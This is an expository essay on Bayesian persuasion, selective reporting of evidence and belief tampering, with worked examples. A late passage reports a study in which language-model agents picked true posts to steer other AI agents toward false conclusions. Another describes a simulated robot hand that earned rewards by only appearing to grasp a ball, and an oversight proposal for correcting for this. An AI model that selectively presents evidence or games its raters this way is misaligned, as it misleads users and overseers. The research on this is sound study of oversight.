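The prosecutor's payoff is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, however sure the judge is. He therefore chooses a signal that makes her certain of innocence whenever she acquits, so that no guilty defendant is acquitted. When she convicts, the signal leaves her only just sure enough of guilt to do so.

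### Which posteriors a signal can produce

The expected-posterior rule turns out to be the only limit on such designs. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some signal produces a given distribution of posteriors exactly when the posteriors average to the prior, a condition they call Bayes plausibility. One direction is the rule itself. For the other, suppose the persuader wants posterior q to occur with overall probability w. He assigns it a result that occurs with probability

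q × w / p if A is true, and (1 − q) × w / (1 − p) if A is false.

If the posteriors average to p, these probabilities add up to 1 in each case, and Bayes' rule gives the listener the posterior q when she sees that result. The prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4. By the formula, the incriminating result has probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if he is innocent.

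A persuader can therefore look for the best set of posteriors that average to the prior, without considering which investigation would produce them. We can find this set using a graph with the judge's credence in guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 for credences below 0.5 and 1 for credences of 0.5 or more. A signal with two results corresponds to two points on this graph, and its expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line between them. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has slope 2, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

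In general, the best line lies on the graph's concave envelope, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff. The envelope has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. For the prosecutor, it equals twice the credence up to 0.5 and 1 after that. The expected payoff of any signal is a weighted average of points on the graph, so it can't exceed the envelope's value at the prior, and some signal reaches that value. The persuader can therefore gain from a signal if and only if the envelope is above the graph at the prior. If the payoff is concave, he does best to reveal nothing, and if it is convex, he does best to reveal everything.

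Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had worked out this construction by 1966. Kamenica (2019) recounts in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that they were studying arms control for the US government, which worried that the Russians might learn something about its arsenal from its negotiating strategy.

The construction's predictions don't always match what happens. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply it to an interest group that funds a study for a politician, who will choose the policy she expects to be best for society. The group's ideal policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed target. If the facts get more than half the weight, the group's payoff is convex and it should fund a fully revealing study. If they get less than half, it should fund no study. But industry-funded studies are often more favourable to the industry than independent ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest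 that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### Two bounds

The expected-posterior rule limits how often a known signal can raise a credence to a given level t. Posteriors are never negative, so the results that take the listener to t or above contribute at least t × P(posterior ≥ t) to the average. The average is p, and therefore

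P(posterior ≥ t) ≤ p / t.

A second bound applies when A is false. The odds form of conditioning says that a result with posterior odds q / (1 − q) has a likelihood ratio equal to those odds divided by the prior odds. Turning this round, the probability of the result given not-A is its probability given A, times the prior odds, times (1 − q) / q. For results that reach t, the last factor is at most (1 − t) / t. Adding up over all of them, and noting that their total probability given A can't exceed 1, gives

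P(posterior ≥ t, if A is false) ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − t) / t.

In the courtroom example, p is 0.3 and t is 0.5. The first bound is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the second is 3/7 × 1 = 3/7. The prosecutor's investigation reaches both, so neither bound can be tighter. The same design reaches both bounds for any t above the prior. The investigation always produces the favourable result if A is true, and produces it as often as the second bound allows if A is false.

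| Prior | Threshold t | Highest chance of reaching t | Highest chance if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 (Nora withdraws) | 0.50 | 0.375 |

If a judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.95, the prosecutor can still get 32% of defendants convicted, including only about one in 44 of those who are innocent.

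Nora withdraws her offer once her credence in flooding reaches 0.4, so a rival who has to use a signal she understands can make her withdraw at most half the time. The surveyor he planted reports damp in every house and makes her withdraw every time. This exceeds that limit because she is wrong about how the surveyor produces his reports.

Commissioning more studies doesn't let a persuader exceed the bounds either. Suppose the persuader orders one study after another and stops as soon as the listener's credence reaches t. If the listener sees all the results, the whole plan, including the stopping rule, is one larger signal, so the same bounds apply. Kamenica makes this point about a prosecutor who can order further tests after seeing the result of the first.

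### When the two sides start from different priors

The model so far assumes that persuader and listener share a prior. If they don't, each still expects their own credence to stay the same on average, but they disagree about how a signal will change the listener's credence on average. Suppose a buyer has a credence of 0.3 that a painting is genuine and will pay a price equal to her credence. A dealer who shares that credence expects an average price of 0.3 whatever test he arranges, so no test is worth anything to him. A dealer who is 80% sure that the painting is genuine expects an average price of 0.8 if he arranges an infallible test.

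*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which the persuader gains from sending a signal for almost every pair of priors, even where he would gain nothing if he and the listener shared a prior. This includes cases where the listener is already mistaken in the persuader's favour. The persuader then avoids revealing everything, but with enough possible states of the world, some partial signal usually still helps him.

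### When the persuader can't commit

The prosecutor's success depends on the judge trusting him to report the outcome, whatever it is. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) splits this assumption, called commitment, into three parts: the listener knows which investigation he chose, he discloses everything, and he can't fabricate results. If all three fail, he will say "guilty" every time and the judge will ignore him. So losing commitment weakens a persuader against a listener who understands her situation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game lets him do better than he does with full commitment.

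How much he loses depends on which part fails and how badly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) analyzes a persuader who commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. The listener knows this probability but can't tell whether he influenced the report she receives. In the courtroom example, an influenced report always incriminates the defendant. As long as the probability of influence is below 3/7, the persuader can compensate by commissioning a more accurate investigation, so that 30 of the 70 innocent defendants still receive an incriminating report and the judge still convicts 60% of all defendants. At exactly 3/7, the investigation has to be perfect. Above 3/7, more than 30 innocent defendants receive incriminating reports, so the judge's credence in guilt after such a report is below 0.5 and the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero. The paper shows that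 such sudden drops can occur, and that in some settings the listener is better off when the persuader has more influence over the report.

Weaker safeguards than full commitment are sometimes enough. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) lets the persuader misreport freely as long as he sends each message as often as he promised. A judge who tracks the totals would notice if a prosecutor incriminated 80% of defendants rather than the promised 60%. The prosecutor could still swap a guilty defendant's report with an innocent one's, but he has no reason to, because he cares only about the number of convictions. The paper finds that any disclosure policy is credible in this sense when the persuader's payoff doesn't depend on the truth.

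Hidden extra studies are a more realistic problem. Drug companies must register some trials in advance, but they can run others after approval and withhold the bad results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a persuader who commits to one public experiment and may then run more in private and show only the results he likes. Having this option doesn't hurt the prosecutor. After an incriminating report the judge already convicts, and after a clearing one she is certain of innocence, so he has no use for another test.

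In an example adapted from Dai and colleagues, an investor puts nothing into a firm if her credence that it is sound is below 1/3, 2 million if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 million if it is higher. If she starts below 1/3, the firm's best public experiment moves her credence either to 0 or to exactly 1/3, where she invests 2 million. But at 1/3 the firm would like to run a conclusive test in secret and publish it only if the result is good, which would raise her investment to 3 million. She knows this, so if the firm publishes nothing further, she suspects a bad result, her credence falls below 1/3, and she invests nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that the firm therefore can't always obtain what it would get with full commitment. This holds only if the investor is unsure how many tests the firm can run. If she knows it can run at most five more, the firm can run five uninformative ones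 and publish them all to prove that it is hiding nothing.

Arieli and Stewart's result is more optimistic for the persuader, even though every study in their model is private. In their example, a buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a product is good and buys if her credence reaches 0.75. With full commitment, the seller could sell to her two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that he can run one study, and after each study has a one-half chance of being able to run another. He uses a study that a good product always passes and a bad one passes with probability 0.2, runs it as often as he can, and shows her a single pass if he gets one. If she took the pass at face value, her credence would rise to 0.83. She allows for failures he may have hidden, so it rises to exactly 0.75, and she buys. He still sells two thirds of the time, but to make up for her suspicion he has to use a more accurate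 study than he would with full commitment.

The two papers differ mainly in what they let the listener believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows her to believe anything. She could respond to conclusive proof that the firm is sound by deciding that it isn't, and the threat of this would deter the firm from running the secret test. That is hard to accept in a model of rational listeners. When Arieli and Stewart require her beliefs to respect the evidence she sees, and the persuader's payoff doesn't depend on the truth, their condition becomes equivalent to the one Dai and colleagues use. In both models her posteriors still average to her prior, so the two bounds still hold without commitment.

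### Rival persuaders and stricter listeners

A second persuader with opposite aims can help the judge more than any limit on the first. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also commission any investigation, and the judge sees both sets of results. Kamenica describes a theorem he proved with Gentzkow, under which an outcome is stable if, at every posterior it produces, each side's payoff lies on its own concave envelope. The prosecutor's payoff does so at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, and the defence lawyer's does so below 0.5 and at 1. Only 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions, so the judge learns the truth and convicts 30% of defendants. If the prosecutor's investigation left her at 0.5, the defence would order another test. The theorem requires that each side be able to produce any signal, which a poor defendant's lawyer usually can't do.

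The judge can also protect herself by announcing a policy before the prosecutor chooses an investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she can bind herself to acquit unless she is certain, he has to choose a fully revealing investigation. In the first bound, this raises t to 1 and limits his chance of conviction to p / 1, or 30%. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) reports a similar result for several persuaders who each observe one part of the truth. For any prior, the listener can commit to a policy that maximizes her payoff while each persuader reports truthfully. But real investigations rarely produce certainty, so a judge who required it would acquit almost everybody.

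### When the listener doesn't know the design

All of this assumes that the listener knows how the signal works and conditions on it. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *Dynamic Information Manipulation Game*, drop the first assumption. Their manipulator secretly replaces the source of a decision-maker's observations, and the decision-maker acts as if the source were unchanged. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) draws a similar contrast between Bayesian persuasion and "reflexive games", in which one party may give the others a false or inconsistent picture of their situation. The assumption about conditioning also matters, as Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2018) show in *Preparing a (quantum) belief system*. If beliefs behave like quantum states, the expected-posterior rule fails and a suitable sequence of measurements can produce any belief.

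The model requires a list of the possible states of the world, and a participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion prompted by worries about persuasive AI, doubted that anyone could usually make one. This is less of a problem for the two bounds, which need only two states, A and not-A. But the listener still has to know how probable each result is in each state, and she may have very little idea if the speaker is unfamiliar.

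### Does this count as manipulation?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the prosecutor as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action", and Kamenica lists "manipulation of beliefs" among the keywords of his survey. By the definition used earlier, the investigation is an attack on the judge's credences. But it fails the test for dependence on concealment, because she already knows that the prosecutor designed it to maximize convictions, and telling her so would change nothing. Her credences are also accurate in the sense that half of the defendants to whom she assigns a 0.5 probability of guilt are in fact guilty.

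The judge is no worse off than she would have been without the prosecutor. If she acquits everyone, 70 of her 100 verdicts are just. With his investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and frees 40 innocent ones, so 70 verdicts are still just. Nora would likewise be no worse off with an openly biased surveyor who always reports damp in a cellar that floods and also reports it in 37.5% of dry ones. At her present credence, buying without a survey is worth 0.8 × $20,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = $10,000 to her. With the survey, she buys half the time and always gets a dry house worth $20,000 to her, which also averages $10,000. A perfect survey would have raised that average to $16,000.

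*Information Bargaining* (2025) compares this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. The listener can always ignore the signal, so the persuader has to leave her at least as well off as she would be without it, and in these examples he leaves her no better off. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, the audience is probably not fully rational.

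That defence applies only to the listener. The judge scores 70 with or without the investigation, but without it she acquits 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent ones. Those innocent people have a serious complaint against the prosecutor, who could have ordered an investigation that cleared them. The judge can complain that he controlled what she could find out and used that control for his own ends. If a bad purpose is enough for manipulation, as Gorin thinks it is in the case of James and Jacques, then the prosecutor manipulates her. On accounts that require concealment he doesn't, and those accounts seem closer to the truth here, because nothing he did made her credences fit her evidence less well.

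## What happens when the listener misjudges how evidence was selected?

The judge knew how the prosecutor had designed his investigation and, in the basic model, that he would report the result whatever it was. Most listeners know much less about the people who inform them. An advocate can exploit this without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to mention.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and Nora gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. An advocate who wants her to believe that the coin favours heads tosses it ten times and gets five heads and five tails. He tells her only about the five heads. If Nora takes this as the whole record, each head multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Five heads multiply them by 7.6, and her credence rises to 0.88. If she knows that he tossed the coin ten times and reports every head but no tails, she can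 work out that the other five tosses were tails. The heads and tails then cancel, and her credence stays at 0.5.

When Nora reaches 0.88, she has conditioned correctly on true statements, but she is wrong about how the advocate selected them. That mistake removes the limits that protected the judge. If the coin favours tails, a signal that Nora understands can move her from 0.5 to odds of 7.6 to 1 that it favours heads at most about 13% of the time. If she misjudges the selection, the advocate only needs to collect five heads. With a coin that favours tails, he gets at least five in ten tosses 37% of the time, and in twenty tosses 95% of the time. In a hundred tosses he can expect forty heads, enough to push a trusting listener's odds past ten million to one.

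### Conditioning on the report

The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do have blue stamps more often than empty ones. If the buyer has to update on every such fact, and he has enough facts to choose from, he can make her believe whatever he likes.

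The standard remedy is to condition on "he told me X" instead of on X. The listener should keep only the worlds in which someone with the speaker's policy for choosing what to report would have said X, which may be far fewer than the worlds in which X is true. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows how much this can matter with a coin that lands one way two thirds of the time, when the listener doesn't know which way. After ten tosses, a reporter says that the fourth, sixth and ninth were heads. If he always reports those three tosses, however they land, the listener's credence that the coin favours heads should rise from 0.5 to 0.89. If he reports all the heads and nothing else, the other seven tosses were tails, and her credence should fall to 0.06.

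The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known case in which "he told me X" is different evidence from X. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 2 and shows her an empty room. If she conditions only on door 2 being empty, she gives doors 1 and 3 a credence of 1/2 each. But she also saw the host choose door 2, and the probability of that choice depends on how he decides which door to open.

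| The host's policy | Chance he opens door 2 if the prize is behind door 1 | Chance he opens door 2 if the prize is behind door 3 | Her credence in door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty door she didn't pick, at random if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens an empty door only if she has picked the prize | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

She sees the same empty room under all three policies. She should switch to door 3 under the first, which is the usual version of the puzzle, but switching is certain to lose under the third.

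Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain when a listener who hears a report that X can safely take the shortcut of conditioning on X alone. By Bayes' rule, her new credence in a world is proportional to her old credence in it times the probability that she would hear the report in that world. If this probability is the same in every world where X is true, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random", it cancels, and she gets the same answer as by conditioning on X. Otherwise, the two answers differ.

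The condition holds automatically when the possible reports don't overlap, as when someone has to say whether a die landed odd or even. It can't hold in the usual Monty Hall game. If the player has picked door 1 and the prize is behind door 3, the host is certain to open door 2, so he would also have to be certain to open door 2 when the prize is behind door 1. Likewise, he is certain to open door 3 when the prize is behind door 2, so he would also have to be certain to open door 3 when the prize is behind door 1. He can't do both, because he opens only one door. The coin advocate violates the condition even more severely, because he reports a particular set of heads with probability 1 if all the other tosses were tails and with probability 0 if any of them was heads.

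The remedy requires a larger set of worlds, which specify what the advocate says as well as how the coin lands. Nora's credence function also has to assign probabilities to his policies. Grünwald and Halpern call the smaller set the naive space and the larger one the sophisticated space. The sophisticated space is still tiny in the Monty Hall problem, but it can be hard to construct for a real speaker.

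One of their examples is Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem. Judy is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory, and headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular half of it. Then the radio fails. To condition on having received this message, she needs a probability for everything headquarters might have said in each place she might be. She would hardly have thought of this message before she heard it. (Abram Demski has proved that for a reasoner whose beliefs are computable, modelling a speaker properly can even be impossible.)

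### When the policy is unknown

A listener who doesn't know a speaker's policy can assign probabilities to several possible policies, as Nora could with the surveyor whom the rival might have sent. Suppose she thinks that the advocate either tossed the coin five times and reported everything, or tossed it ten times and reported only the heads. The report of five heads takes her to 0.88 if she is sure he reported everything, to 0.75 if she gives selective reporting a probability of 0.1, and to 0.57 if she gives it a probability of 0.5.

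These numbers depend on her having sensible probabilities for the policies. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) offers a rule for listeners who have none. In its example, somebody throws a fair die and truthfully says that the result is between 1 and 4. His only other option was to say that it is between 3 and 6. Conditioning on the statement gives the number 3 a probability of 1/4. But if he chooses between the statements at random whenever both are true, then in 6,000 throws he will say "between 1 and 4" about 3,000 times, and only about 500 of those throws will be threes, so the right probability is 1/6.

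If the listener doesn't know how the speaker chooses what to tell her, van Ommen and colleagues have her assume he is trying to make her task as hard as possible, and pick the probabilities that minimize her worst-case expected loss. When they score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, she should assign 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. In Monty Hall, the same method gives the familiar 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching.

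This guarantee is useful, but she still has to know every statement the speaker could have made and trust that the one he made is true. In some games, the answer also depends on how the predictions are scored. As van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge, few real speakers want to be as uninformative as possible. The rival buyer, for example, wants Nora to overestimate the chance of a flood, but he would happily give her good information about everything else.

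Readers of scientific research can sometimes estimate how published results were selected. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reviews ways to detect and measure selective publication, such as examining the distribution of published p-values or systematically trying to replicate results. Someone reading a single pamphlet has no comparable way to estimate how its evidence was selected.

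A listener can also correct too much. If the advocate had tossed the coin only five times and got five heads, but Nora was certain that he had hidden five tails, she would stay at 0.5 when she should be at 0.88. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument, since selected evidence, such as the blue stamp, is still evidence. Someone who is annoyed by an argument against her side probably knows her own side's best arguments already, so she has no reason to assume that the speaker is hiding more good ones.

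According to the essay, a listener should be much more careful when she hears about a question for the first time and from one side only. A second advocate with the opposite aim helps a great deal. If one reports all the heads and the other all the tails, Nora can take both reports at face value and arrive at 0.5 without knowing how either advocate chooses what to report. Courts rely on opposing advocates in this way, but many questions have more than two sides, and some sides have nobody to argue for them.

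### Propaganda made of real studies

In December 1953, the heads of the big American tobacco companies agreed to answer research on smoking and cancer with research of their own. The following year, their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable findings. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented this campaign, but its effect on people's beliefs is hard to judge from the history alone, since smoking was popular and the industry also gave money to politicians.

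In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner isolated the effect of selection in a simulation. Their scientists choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new one is in fact better and works, say, 55% of the time. In each round, every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on a number of patients, shares the result with some colleagues, and conditions on their combined results. Policy makers start with a credence below 0.5 that the new treatment is better. They run no trials but listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

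Weatherall and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times, with between 4 and 50 scientists. They excluded the runs in which the scientists failed to reach the truth, which were at most 10% of the total. In many versions, all the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth, while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. This happened even though nobody had falsified a result and the scientists had published all of theirs.

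The propagandist had little to pass on when studies were large, because large studies rarely gave misleading results. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will find that it fails more often than it works, but fewer than one in a thousand studies of 1,000 patients will. Policy makers also did better when they listened to a larger share of the scientists. Adding scientists didn't generally help policy makers who kept listening to the same number of scientists, because the new ones produced more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on.

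In a second version, the propagandist runs his own studies and publishes only those that favour the old treatment. His best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, he can run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the roughly 450 in which the new treatment fails. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment, leaving him with nothing to publish.

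The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model condition on each result but not on the propagandist's selection of results, so it is too generous to say that they "rationally update on all evidence available to them". They also count a study twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the pattern was similar.

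Studies that mislead a listener who takes them at face value can be strong evidence for the truth to one who knows how they were selected. Suppose twenty scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a policy maker hears only from the propagandist, who sends her five studies with four successes each. If she takes these at face value, they divide her odds that the treatment is better by about 7. But if she knows that there were twenty studies and that he passes on every unfavourable one, she can infer that the other fifteen had at least five successes each. Together, the twenty studies multiply her original odds by more than 50.

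Evidence can be selected misleadingly even without a propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round, and the policy makers took longer to accept the better treatment. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a community that punishes anyone who reports fewer than three facts favourable to its politics for each unfavourable one. Because everyone's reports lean the same way, comparing them doesn't expose the bias the way it would expose a single biased reporter. The essay concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind" and recommends that people who filter what they say at least let their listeners know how they do it.

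*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment in which the listeners were AI agents built on language models. They analysed social media posts about six real events that had given rise to rumours, while other agents chose true posts to suggest a false conclusion. Across 14 models, the listeners accepted the false conclusion 74.4% of the time on average with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Open-weight models designed for reasoning were often more susceptible than ordinary ones, but proprietary models showed the opposite trend.

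Hu and colleagues note that their simulation had no organic counter-narratives, which would have worked against the selection as a second advocate does. The success rates are therefore probably a poor guide to what would happen on a real platform, but they show that these models often failed to allow for the possibility that somebody had chosen what they were reading.

### Choosing the interpretation afterwards

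An advocate can also try to change how a listener interprets the evidence without changing the evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), the listener already has the data, and the persuader offers a "model", a set of likelihoods that specify how probable those data are in each state of the world. The listener compares it with her default, the model she would otherwise use, and adopts whichever makes the data more probable given her prior. She then conditions on the data as usual.

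In their example, Pat believes that 20% of managed investment funds are good. He also believes that a good fund has high returns in a given year with probability 0.75, and a bad one with probability 0.25. A particular fund had high returns last year. Under his default model, the probability of high returns was 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, so his credence that the fund is good is 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%. He will invest if his credence reaches 50%.

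A broker could claim that only good funds ever have high returns, which would make Pat certain that the fund is good if he believed it. But high returns would then have a probability of only 0.2, compared with 0.35 under Pat's own model, so he rejects the claim. The broker's best option is to claim that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This model also gives the data a probability of 0.35. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that ties go to the persuader, so Pat adopts the broker's model, his credence that the fund is good rises to 0.2 / 0.35, or 57%, and he invests.

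The general limit is

new credence in A ≤ prior credence in A / probability of the data under the default model,

and it applies to every state of the world, including not-A. The proof is short. Under any model, the new credence in A is the prior times P(data given A), divided by the probability of the data. P(data given A) can't exceed 1, and Pat won't adopt a model that makes the data less probable than his default does. Conversely, if he is willing to consider any likelihoods, the broker can find a model that produces any credence within these limits.

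Pat is therefore easiest to mislead when the data surprise him. If his prior were 10%, high returns would have a probability of 0.3 under his default, and the broker could raise his belief to at most 33%. But if the fund had very high returns, with a probability of only 0.07 under his default, the limit would be above 1 and the broker could make him certain.

The prosecutor had to fix his investigation before anyone knew the result, so the judge's possible credences averaged to her prior. The broker speaks after the result is in, and can tell a different story for each one. If the fund's returns had been low, which is 65% likely under Pat's default, the broker could have said that good funds always start slowly and that 56% of bad ones do too. Pat's credence would then have been 0.2 / 0.65, or 31%. Weighted by the probabilities Pat gives the two results, his later credence averages 0.35 ×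 0.57 + 0.65 × 0.31 = 0.40, twice his prior. With n possible results, the average can reach n times the prior, as long as Pat considers each result at least as probable as his prior. The broker's two stories contradict each other, since good funds can't always have high returns and also always have low ones, but Pat hears only one of them.

An example about an entrepreneur shows the same flexibility with more natural models. Her first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who starts with a uniform prior over her chance of success, and assumes that this chance never changes, should estimate a 57% chance that her next company succeeds. A persuader suggests that she changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This model raises the estimate to 80%, and it also makes her record five times as probable as the investor's model does (8.3% instead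 of 1.7%). If the investor will consider any model, the persuader can raise the estimate to 99%.

The investor errs because she has no prior over models and ignores that the persuader chose this one after seeing the record. If she had begun with a credence of 0.9 that the entrepreneur's chance of success was constant, and divided the other 0.1 equally among the four points at which it could have changed, conditioning on the record would have given her an estimate of 61%. Coherence alone doesn't prevent the error, because an investor who has never thought of a model has no credence in it to update. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that persuasion still works to varying degrees when listeners average the models they hear or demand a better fit from biased speakers.

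Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a likely real case of such a misjudgment in Jim Collins's business book *Good to Great*, which chose 11 companies because they had beaten the stock market for 15 years and then explained how they had become great. They calculate that a model in which the companies had changed fitted their returns eight times better than one in which they hadn't. In the nearly twenty years after the book came out, the same companies did slightly worse than average.

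Competition between a prosecutor and a defence lawyer leads the judge to the truth when each can order any investigation. But if they can only offer interpretations of evidence that everyone has seen, and the jurors will consider any interpretation, the jurors give the verdict they would have given without the evidence. The better an interpretation explains the evidence, the less it moves people from their prior, so a lawyer who is content with the jurors' prior can always win by arguing that the evidence was bound to turn out as it did. An opponent who insists on the true interpretation also does poorly. In the example of the entrepreneur, the persuader can reach 99% against such an opponent, but only 76% against one who offers whichever interpretation best supports the correct estimate.

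### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can make the same kind of mistake when they judge the behaviour of AI systems. Developers often train these systems on human ratings, and the raters may see only part of what the system did. In an early case from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes believed the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. This training favours whatever looks good to evaluators, which has much the same effect as an advocate choosing what to show them.

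*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that developers correct for this when they interpret the ratings. If they know that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can count her approval as approval of grasping and train the system to grasp the ball, without having to change her mind or give her a better camera.

Earlier work represented the evaluator's belief as a probability distribution over every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré think people don't form such distributions and nobody could write one down. Their model instead uses a list of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", with a number for how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present. Her rating is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much she values the feature. If we have enough ratings and know what she believed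 when she gave each one, we can solve for her values.

This works fully only if her beliefs vary enough across what she sees. If the robot also sometimes knocks over a vase, but always out of the camera's view, she never believes that a vase has fallen, so her ratings contain no information about how much she would mind. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine her values for every possible behaviour if the combinations of features she comes to believe in span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations that can occur.

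The method shifts the listener's problem to the developer, who now needs an accurate model of the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features a real person uses. They suggest using a model broad enough to include the true one, perhaps built from the internal representations of large AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and they haven't tested it on human evaluators.

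## How can an agent tell learning from tampering?

Selected evidence and slanted interpretations mislead a listener through an update she makes herself. A drug, brainwashing or an altered memory changes her credences without such an update. The pill that raised Nora's credence from 0.2 to 0.99 overnight left her coherent and gave her no evidence to check for bias. She had a better chance of recognizing the tampering on Monday, by asking herself what she thought of the beliefs she was about to acquire.

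### Trusting one's later self

In 1984 van Fraassen gave an exact form to his principle of deferring to one's later opinions, and called it Reflection:

P(A given that my later credence in A is r) = r.

Someone who obeys Reflection would become 90% confident of A now if she found out that she will be 90% confident of it next week. Averaging over her possible future levels of confidence, weighted by their probabilities, shows that Reflection implies the expected-posterior rule. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published that rule in "The Prevision of a Prevision" a year before van Fraassen published Reflection ("prevision" is de Finetti's word for an expected value). Goldstein and van Fraassen extended the rule from signals that the agent understands to changes of belief whose causes she can't describe in advance.

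Suppose Nora has credence 0.3 in A, the proposition that the council will build a road past the house. Tomorrow she will meet a planning officer. She is 80% sure that he is honest and will show her the council's decision. Her remaining 20% is on his working for the rival buyer, in which case he will hypnotize her into certainty that the road is coming, whatever the council has decided. She takes his honesty to be independent of whether A is true.

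| What happens | Probability | Her later credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Honest officer, road coming | 0.24 | 1 |
| Honest officer, no road | 0.56 | 0 |
| Hypnosis, road coming | 0.06 | 1 |
| Hypnosis, no road | 0.14 | 1 |

Her expected later credence is 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.44, above her present 0.3. She becomes certain in three of the four cases, and the road is coming in two of them. P(A given later certainty) is therefore 0.30 / 0.44, or 0.68, whereas Reflection would require it to be 1.

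A crooked officer who used a forged document instead of hypnosis would do less harm. If Nora remembered the 20% chance of forgery, she would condition on seeing the document, and her credence would rise only to 0.68. Her later credences would average 0.44 × 0.68 = 0.30, as the rule requires. The hypnotist does more harm than the forger because he also removes her suspicion.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) sorts the published counterexamples to Reflection into six types. In David Christensen's, you are about to take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget this meal. Because you have spaghetti one evening in ten, your credence that you had it this evening will then be 0.1,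 but it would be foolish to adopt that credence while you are eating it. In Frank Arntzenius's, a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains, knowing that if she had gone by sea, her escorts would have replaced her memories with memories of mountains. She forgets nothing, but once she arrives, her memories are no longer useful evidence of her route, and her credence that she came through the mountains drops from 1 to 1/2.

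Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Briggs builds that exception into the principle. An agent has to obey Reflection if she is certain that she will update by conditioning, and only on truths. If she isn't certain, she should subtract a correction D:

P(A given that my later credence is r) = r − D,

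where D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. If Nora ends up certain, there is a 0.20 / 0.44 = 45% chance that the hypnotist did it, and in that case her evidence supports only 0.3. So D is 0.45 × 0.7, or 0.32, which takes her from 1 back to 0.68.

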